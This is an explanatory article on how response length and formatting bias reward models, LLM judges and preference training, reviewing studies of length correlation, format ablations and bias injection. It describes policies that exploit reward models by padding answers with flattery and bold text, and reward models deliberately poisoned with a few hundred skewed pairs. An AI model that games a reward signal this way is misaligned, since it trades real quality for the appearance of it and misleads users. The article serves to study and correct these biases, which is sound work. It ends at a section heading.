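# Response Length and Formatting as Hidden Drivers of Reward-Model and Preference-Training Gains

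## Preference training and the problem of length

Preference training is a stage of building an AI assistant in which developers train a language model on judgments, made by people or by another language model, of which of two answers is better. It helped turn programs that only continue text into assistants that people want to use. It also tends to make answers longer and fill them with bullet points and bold text. Whether the answers also get better, and by how much, is harder to establish than the published scores suggest.

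Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer reads, "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." Another starts with "Great question!", adds a bold heading, splits the instructions into three bullet points, and repeats the time at the end. Both answers are correct and contain the same facts. A rater who has to choose between them picks the second, perhaps because it looks more thorough.

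The label for that choice records only which answer won, not why. Since the two answers differ only in padding and layout, a model trained on this pair can learn only that padding and layout are preferred. Real training data also contain many pairs in which the longer answer won because it contained more useful information, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the labels alone.

### The training pipeline

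Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the classic recipe for the method from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained in 2022. Developers first train a base model, which can only continue a text, on roughly 10,000 example answers. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model responds to questions in the expected way and is the usual baseline for measuring what preference training adds.

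The next step is to collect preference pairs, in which the SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. For InstructGPT, this step covered about 33,000 prompts. The picks are noisy even when raters are careful. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts and found that the researchers agreed with one another on the better summary only 73% of the time.

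Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that produces the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

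$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so the loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Only the gap matters, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Rewarding any feature that tends to accompany the raters' choices will reduce the loss, and the number of bullet points can be such a feature.

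The last step uses the reward model to change the answers. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and a second network predicts that score. A small update then makes the answer's words more likely if the score beat the prediction and less likely if it fell short. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no prediction network. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as estimating how good an answer is by evaluating several answers. Each answer is therefore compared with others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Best-of-N is a cruder method that leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the answer with the highest reward out of N samples. Stiennon and colleagues used values of N up to 2,048.

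In all of these, the reward model scores the whole answer. If the padded egg answer scores above its group's average, GRPO makes every part of it more likely, including "Great question!"

A policy that simply chased reward would drift into text unlike anything the reward model had met in training, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty. The quantity that the policy maximizes is the reward minus this penalty:

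$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the fraction compares how likely the policy and the SFT model are to write that answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which gives the penalty its name. Stiennon and colleagues intended the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

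The penalty does not stop a small bias from growing. In the standard solution, given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the ideal policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales. Suppose the SFT model writes the short and the padded egg answer equally often, and the reward model scores the padded one 0.5 higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it 62% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would favor the padded answer over the short one in the same proportion. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. Some published runs go lower still; *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04 as its normal setting. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, so these numbers are roughly an upper limit, but a mild preference among raters can plausibly become a fixed habit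 in the model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the growth in length after training far exceeds the difference in length between the answers raters chose and those they rejected.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves.

Leading developers now run many more training stages than the classic recipe had. According to Lambert, a growing share of computing power goes to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Preference training is still used, mostly to shape style. The last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combined the two, using checkable problems along with reward models trained on preferences for everything else.

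### What counts as a gain

Papers on preference training report gains, and the word covers three different measurements.

The first is a higher reward score. Training directly optimizes this score, so a rise shows little more than that the optimization worked. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far the score can be trusted by training policies with different KL penalties and asking people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written reference summaries. Under light optimization, people liked the summaries better. Under heavier optimization, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human judgment.

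A higher win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's, is closer to what developers want than a higher reward. The judges can be people, but an LLM judge (a language model that decides which answer is better) is far cheaper, and much of the research relies on one. But judges may like long answers for the same reasons as the raters who supplied the training data. If they do, reward and win rate will rise together, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the answers have improved. Singhal and colleagues, who report both, warn that their simulated judges may have length biases of their own.

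Better performance on tasks with checkable answers is the hardest of the three to fake with layout, because formatting cannot correct a wrong answer. Lambert quotes a note from the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved their results with human judges but worsened them on benchmarks. The developers of a later model, Olmo 3, faced a similar choice between versions and chose one with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over those that LLM judges rated highest. However, checkable tasks cover only part of what people ask for. An assistant that got better at calming someone down before a presentation, for example, would show no gain on a mathematics test.

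### Length bias and format bias

Length bias is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers that their quality does not justify. Preferring a longer answer is not always a bias, because extra length is often useful. Lambert contrasts two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model offers one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The modern answer is many times longer and heavily formatted, but it also recommends morning light, a fixed time for getting up, and seeing a clinician if the problem persists, so a reader has good reason to prefer it. Stiennon and colleagues make a similar point about summaries. A longer summary covers more of the post and a shorter one is quicker to read, so which is better depends on the trade-off the reader wants.

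A workable definition of length bias has to say what should stay fixed while length varies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) require only that length make no difference to the reward when answers are equally correct, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. They test this on grade-school mathematics, where one can shorten or lengthen a solution without changing whether it is correct. The test is much harder to run outside mathematics, because somebody has to decide which sentences of an essay or a piece of advice are padding.

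Format bias is a preference for lists, bold text, headers, emojis and similar features that the content does not justify. It is easier to isolate than length bias, because one can remove the formatting without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a given formatting pattern, removed the pattern, and had various models choose between the two versions. They considered a judge unbiased if it picked each version half the time.

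That standard is arguably too strict, since numbered steps do help someone following a recipe. Zhang and colleagues reply that even if people like a format, a policy can add more of it more easily than it can improve what the answer says, so training that samples from the policy and rewards the result will tend to overuse it. The features are simple enough that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and bold text by counting the asterisks that mark it.

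### A side effect that researchers noticed early

Longer outputs have accompanied preference training since 2020. Stiennon and colleagues restricted their training data to posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), partly to limit the effect of length on the results, but their models still learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over supervised training. After they corrected for length, people preferred that model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, about five points less than before.

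Singhal and colleagues considered later work less careful. They cite five more papers from 2021 to 2023 that observed the same growth in length, and write that the field "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". That explanation became hard to defend after their own experiments, in which length accounted for most of the rise in reward on two of three datasets.

The problem persists. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real comparisons in which people chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. Five publicly available reward models agreed with the human choice in only 33% of these pairs on average, below the 50% expected by chance, and one agreed in just 20%. Because the test includes only pairs in which favoring the longer answer is wrong, it cannot show how often longer answers are better.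 The reward models were also fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

To evaluate a reported improvement, researchers need to know how much better the trained model's answers are than the SFT model's when they are neither longer nor more heavily formatted. For reward scores, they can compare answers of similar length from before and after training. For win rates, they can estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Both methods can discard real improvement, because some of the added length may be useful. Answers of equal length can also differ in other features that sway a judge without making the answer better, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user.

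## How reward models learn to favor longer answers

In most preference datasets, the longer answer wins slightly more often than the shorter one, but a reward model trained on such data can give scores that correlate strongly with length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced how this happens by training reward models on three public datasets and checking which pairs the models had learned from.

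### A mild skew in the labels

The three datasets were labeled in different ways. In WebGPT, people picked the winner in each of about 19,600 pairs of paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 of its pairs. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each of 40,000 conversational pairs. The reply written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the loser, without anyone judging the pair. Answers average 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

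If a preference dataset had no length skew, a rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the label half the time. It agreed 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. RLCD has the largest skew even though no human raters labeled it, so raters' preference for thorough-looking text can't be the only source. The skew in RLCD most likely arises because a model instructed to be unhelpful writes less.

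Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in 14 widely used preference datasets, where the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones (*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*). The difference can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of less than 2%.

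### A strong correlation in the scores

Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model per dataset, starting from Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They ended training when accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving, usually after one or two passes through the data. Then they scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt and computed the correlation between score and length within each set. A correlation of 1 means scores rise with length in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. At 0.72, length accounts for about half the variance in scores.

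Labels that favor the longer answer only 56% of the time can produce a correlation of 0.72 between reward and length, because the first number measures how often the longer answer wins and the second measures how closely the model's scores track length. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would do best on WebGPT by giving the longer answer a reward 0.23 higher, since under the Bradley-Terry model that gap corresponds to a 55.7% chance of winning. It would be wrong on 44% of the pairs, yet its scores would depend only on length. A high correlation therefore doesn't require strongly skewed labels, only that the model found little besides length to predict them. This fits WebGPT, where the trained model picked the right answer 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

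RLCD fits this pattern less well. Its reward model reached 80% accuracy, 17 points above the length rule, so it must have learned a good deal besides length. Yet its scores still correlated with length at 0.67. Perhaps it learned something that usually comes with length, such as the amount of detail.

Even a reward gap of 0.23 can have a large effect in the next step. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300.

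The labels also determine whether a reward model favors longer or shorter answers. When the same researchers used Anthropic's data to train a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, the correlation with length was about −0.3. This is unsurprising, since a short refusal is usually harmless. Model size seemed to matter less, as a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one on the three helpfulness datasets.

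### Which pairs the models learn from

To find out where the preference for length came from, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data and tracked individual pairs of answers. After each pass, they recorded the model's "confidence" on each pair, which is the reward of the answer labeled the winner minus the reward of the loser. Confidence is positive when the model scores the winning answer higher. They averaged it over the last four passes, leaving out the first as too noisy.

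For most pairs, the models gave the two answers almost the same reward, and this hardly changed with more training, so they learned very little from most of the data. The researchers then sorted the pairs by confidence, from confidently wrong to confidently right, and computed how often the winner was the longer answer in each slice. That share rose steadily along the scale. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs the model got confidently right. In those it got confidently wrong, people had mostly preferred the shorter answer, but the model had given the longer one a higher reward. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

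Their explanation is that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has an outsized effect on a model that can learn little from the rest. This is plausible, but the plot alone does not establish it. Any reward model whose scores rise with length, for whatever reason, will show large positive gaps where the longer answer won and large negative gaps where it lost. A better test is to remove the easy pairs and retrain the model.

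### Three attempts to fix the data

Singhal and colleagues ran that test along with two other changes to the training data.

- **Balancing by length.** They grouped pairs by how many tokens longer or shorter the winner was, in steps of ten, and discarded pairs until winning by a given margin was as common as losing by it.
- **Random pairs.** They added 25% more pairs, in which an answer that had lost on its own prompt now wins against an answer that had won on a different prompt. A poor answer about boiling eggs should beat a good answer about tire pressure if the question was about eggs. Length is no help here. If anything it misleads a little, since losing answers tend to be shorter than winning ones.
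- **Dropping easy pairs.** They kept about half of the data, the pairs on which an earlier reward model had shown low confidence.

They then trained policies with PPO on the resulting reward models. They compared the policies using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. In the table, the win rate is against the policy from the standard reward model.

| Dataset | Training data | Reward model accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Win rate |
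|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| | Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| | Easy pairs dropped | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| | Random pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| | Easy pairs dropped | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
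| RLCD | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| | Random pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| | Easy pairs dropped | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The correlation with length vanished, and the reward model still picked the right answer 62% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers have other features that are easy to learn. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's much longer ones. That preference may partly reflect truncation. The standard policy averaged 257 tokens against a limit of 256, so many of its answers probably broke off in mid-sentence, which a judge would mark down. But the policy from the random-pair model ran just as long and won 58% of the time, so a better reward model can help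 without any shortening.

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but accuracy fell nine points to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some loss was inevitable because the test pairs kept their length skew, which a model that ignores length can't exploit. That skew accounts for less than six points of the drop, and training on fewer pairs may explain the rest.

Balancing had little effect on RLCD. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy lost to the standard one. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that a few easy, length-biased pairs can dominate even balanced data. It may also be that balancing changes how often the longer answer wins but leaves in place other features that accompany length. If the winning replies in RLCD contain more specifics, a reward model can learn to reward specifics from perfectly balanced data, and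 longer answers will then score higher because they contain more of them. In that case much of the remaining 0.62 would not be bias in the sense used here, but the correlation alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The results of dropping the easy pairs only partly support their theory. The correlation fell substantially on Stack but barely changed on WebGPT, where the theory should apply best.

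Adding random pairs was the only change that never hurt accuracy, and it cut the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt by a third to a half. On WebGPT, it shortened the policy's answers from 230 tokens to 139 while the judges remained evenly split, so the extra 90 tokens had added no quality they could detect. On RLCD, the answers got longer even though the correlation fell, so the correlation is evidently a poor predictor of how long the trained policy's answers will be.

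These results are from 2023, and the models are now several generations old. Later tests of public reward models found the same tendency but did not repeat the analysis of its causes. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same questions concisely, normally and in detail, and scored the answers with ten commonly used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The five reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 also tended to favor longer answers.

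### Length as a confounder

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treated the same problem as a question of cause and effect in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of conversations with human preference labels. The models' scores also rose with response length, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39 depending on the base model. They computed these correlations over an evaluation set rather than within single prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues.

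In their account, some properties of a prompt and an answer cause people to prefer the answer, and length is a nuisance feature that correlates with those properties. Length may share a cause with them, as when someone who knows more about a subject writes an answer that is both better and longer, or it may enter through data collection, if annotators tend to prefer longer text. Either way, length is much easier to pick up than helpfulness, so the reward model learns it as a shortcut.

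A reward model's reliance on length is hard to detect with ordinary testing. Held-out pairs from the same dataset contain the same link between length and quality, so a reward model that relies on it can look accurate. Once a policy starts training on the scores, it can lengthen an answer about cooking eggs by adding "Great question!" and repeating the cooking time, without adding any new information. The reward model is then scoring answers whose length is no longer linked to their quality.

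Shen and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by training two reward models together, a technique called a product of experts. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the other had 560 million. They trained the smaller model with a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input to obscure the text's meaning, which should push it toward crude features such as length. During training, the two models' outputs are combined into one prediction. If the small model already predicts the label for a pair of answers, the loss on that pair is low and the main model learns little from it. The researchers then used only the main model to train the policy.

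The results were modest. With Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, as the starting model, average answer length on the Helpful and Harmless prompts fell from 689 to 586, still above the SFT model's 513. Human evaluators preferred the new policy to ordinary PPO 57% of the time in a small sample. In the best case, the correlations fell from 0.39 to between 0.24 and 0.30.

The second model probably learned some real quality as well as length, and the method would then steer the main model away from both. In a comparison across four model sizes, the expert that was supposed to learn only bias agreed with the human labels almost as often as the main expert did, at 66.7% against 67.5% for the largest size. Always picking the longer answer did no better than 63% on any of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied.

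A deeper difficulty is that the labels don't reveal whether raters value what a longer answer contains or only its length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved that no quantity of votes can settle this. They give each rater $k$ a number $\theta_k$, the bonus that this rater adds to an answer just for being long. When answer A is long and answer B is short, the probability that rater $k$ prefers A is

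$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B + \theta_k)}}$$

If the true reward of every long answer rises by some amount $c$ and every rater's bonus for length falls by the same $c$, the sum $r_A - r_B + \theta_k$ stays the same, and so does every predicted vote. The votes can therefore show that one rater likes length more than another, but not whether long answers are worth more or all the raters overvalue them equally. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that deciding how much of the preference for length to count as bias is a normative decision. Evidence from outside the votes about what longer answers offer could inform it.

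### When the longer answer deserves to win

Hu and colleagues argue that judges mostly respond to what length brings with it. They split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $z$ the answer. $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, and is supposed to be independent of length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which grows as text becomes more varied but not when it repeats itself. On this view, length affects the verdict mainly by adding information.

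To test the split, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, under various prompts. GPT-4 then judged each answer against its own ordinary answer, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. In one set of tests, they changed the desirability while keeping the entropy roughly constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic answers won far less than half the time, as did wordy answers full of unrelated detail. Prompts that asked for relevance or sound logic raised the win rate above 50%. Pasting the same answer three times, which triples the length without adding information, lowered the win rate.

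The other set varied how much the answers covered and left desirability alone. With GPT-4 as the judge, concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. Concise answers did even worse with the human evaluators, 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry, winning 11% of the time to 62% for detailed ones.

Longer answers raised the win rate only up to a point. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers in fixed length ranges, the win rate rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, although the entropy was still rising. They attributed the drop to very long answers being less desirable, for example because they were less consistent.

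The experiments are good evidence that judges do not reward raw length, at least in crude forms like repetition, but weaker evidence that judges are *right* to prefer the longer answer. Entropy measures how much varied content a text contains, not whether the reader wanted it. In one of the study's examples, a model was asked whether a tweet was offensive and answered with several hundred words about context, nuance and respectful dialogue. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one, while the human evaluators preferred the short one. The long answer may well have had more information mass, but the extra information wasn't needed to answer the question. How much information is enough depends on the question, and some later methods are designed to learn a different length preference for each query.

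Extra information can also be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines models that judge answers to questions about an image. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above random guessing. The judges had apparently been choosing the more informative answer and relying too little on the image, which worked as long as that answer was usually correct. Shen and colleagues describe the same weakness in reward models, but with length instead of information.

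### Human raters and LLM judges since 2025

In recent measurements, people still chose the longer answer more often than not, and LLM judges usually did so more often than people. In MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 judgments from 227 identified annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that the longer answer won 73% of the judgments when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. This is much higher than the 56% on WebGPT, though some of the difference must come from leaving out pairs of similar length.

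*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and LLM judges rated the same 2,205 pairs of answers, in seven languages, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Across these criteria, people favored the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and twelve LLM judges did so in 64.9%. The gap with people varied a lot by judge and was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the English pairs, GPT-5 chose the longer answer less often than people did.

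If human choices are the standard, the surplus of 4.7 points counts as bias in the judges. On overall quality, the surplus was about zero when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. But the human standard is unsteady. People favored the longer answer in 54% of the English comparisons and 77% of the Hindi ones, and each comparison had only one annotator. The answers came from partly different models in different languages, so language alone may not explain the difference.

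Smaller studies also find that models used as judges favor longer answers. In a test from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o's choice differed from the human one 419 times. In 248 of those cases, it picked a long answer over the concise one that people had preferred. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that when people had rated two spoken answers as equally good, every audio model tested as a judge favored the longer one.

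None of this establishes whether the human preference is justified. Changing the length of an answer and asking the same people again comes closer to showing this. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with practicing lawyers, using Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work on 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about depth, precision, completeness and similar traits. The lawyers picked the better version 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the researchers could not tell whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

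They therefore reversed the lengths. For 300 earlier judgments, they kept the excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one. The old version had been shorter than the excellent answer, and the new one was longer by the same amount. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs. The excellent answer won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

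Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. Let $L$ be the advantage that the excellent answer gets from being longer and $Q$ its advantage from everything else. If being shorter hurts exactly as much as being longer helps, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance went with length, and one-third was left. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. The researchers also warn that it does not prove bias, because a model that writes twice as much about a contract may add useful analysis.

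Another of their results makes it seem more likely that the lawyers took a shortcut, reacting to which document was longer and not to how much more it contained. In the original comparisons, the lawyers picked the better version 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If they had been rewarding the extra analysis, a gap of 1,000 words or more should arguably have swayed them more than a gap of 300. They also worked fast, with a median of under two minutes per comparison.

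Medical answers can be judged against a clearer outside standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of the answers' accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to be rated lower on the dimensions that matter most for safety. A reward model trained on those preferences would learn to favor longer answers even though the extra length had not made them safer.

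## Lists, bold text and other formatting

Researchers can test whether a formatting feature itself sways a judge or reward model by deleting that feature from an answer, keeping the words the same, and having the judge compare the two versions. A judge unaffected by the feature would choose each version about half the time. Counting the bold text in winning answers can't isolate the feature's effect.

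### Removing one feature at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on six features, including an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are". They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and collected answers from seven small open models. For each feature, they selected 200 answers that contained it, then removed it to make a second version of each. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

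| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
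| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

GPT-4 Turbo, Skywork-Critic and Pairwise-model compare two answers directly, while the other four models score each answer on its own. Two of the figures for lists are doubtful, because the paper's separate counts of wins and ties give 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr-Beta instead.

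With 200 pairs, an unbiased judge would choose the version with a given feature between 43% and 57% of the time in about 95% of tests, so most of these preferences are real. Nearly all the models prefer bold text. They disagree more about the other features, especially emojis. Skywork-Critic almost always prefers the version with emojis, while FsfairX prefers the version without them in 85% of pairs. Policies trained on different reward models from this group could therefore learn quite different habits.

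The averages also hide how many comparisons end in ties. GPT-4 Turbo rated 53% of the list comparisons as ties, preferred the list in 44.5%, and preferred the other response in 2.5%.

Neither retraining on debiasing data nor scoring attributes separately removed format bias in general. OffsetBias-RM is FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several known biases, though not format bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. ArmoRM, which scores an answer on several separate attributes, shows no preference for lists but favors bold text 98% of the time.

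Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once it had bold text or a numbered list. One prompt asked for the length of the shadow of a 60-meter building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reached the correct 148.51 meters, but B set out the mathematics more rigorously. The other prompt asked what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often such reversals happen, and in neither did formatting lead GPT-4 to prefer a wrong answer.

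### From a few skewed pairs to a habit

Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a format bias to see how little data it takes. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted the examples that contained the feature they were studying. They then added a small number of answer pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had the feature, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

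| Share of skewed pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most 100 pairs and 0.70% at most 500.

These pairs probably have a larger effect, however, than a similar number of naturally occurring ones would. In an ordinary pair, the winner may also be more accurate or more complete, and the reward model can learn from any of those differences. In the added pairs, only formatting can explain the label, and Zhang and colleagues made them in the same way as the test pairs. But natural data contain many more pairs with formatted answers. When the researchers left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback, the resulting reward model preferred bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in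 92.5%.

The next question is what a policy does with such a reward model. Zhang and colleagues took a reward model with both added biases and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter SFT model that almost never wrote bold text. They compared three methods:

- **Offline DPO.** The SFT model writes five answers to every prompt before training starts. The reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on those pairs.
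- **Online DPO.** The prompts come in three rounds, and the policy writes new answers at the start of each round. The reward model therefore judges the policy's current habits and not those of the SFT model.
- **PPO.** The policy writes answers and receives scores throughout training.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school math | Competition math | Coding |
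|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

All three methods made the policy use more formatting, but the online methods increased bold text much more than offline DPO did. This is probably because the SFT model used bold text in fewer than 1 in 200 answers, so the offline pairs contained hardly any for the reward model to favor. In online training, once the policy learns to use a little bold text, it produces more in the next round, and the reward model favors those answers again. The SFT model already used lists often, and PPO's list use ended up only two points above offline DPO's.

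The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and statistically adjusts for length. The online DPO policy's win rate more than tripled, while its mathematics and coding scores changed by less than four points. The higher win rate may be due partly to better writing and partly to bold text, which GPT-4 tends to favor and the adjustment doesn't correct for. The experiment doesn't show how much bold text contributed.

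Frequent bold text can also appear when researchers haven't deliberately poisoned the reward model. The table of results includes a publicly released model that another team had trained with online DPO, from the same SFT model and without any added pairs. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased policies.

Offline DPO also increased both bold text and lists when it started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already formats heavily. This happened under all four reward models tested, including the one with no added pairs. Best-of-N has a similar effect without any training. Under the reward model with both biases, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

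### Training a reward model to ignore format

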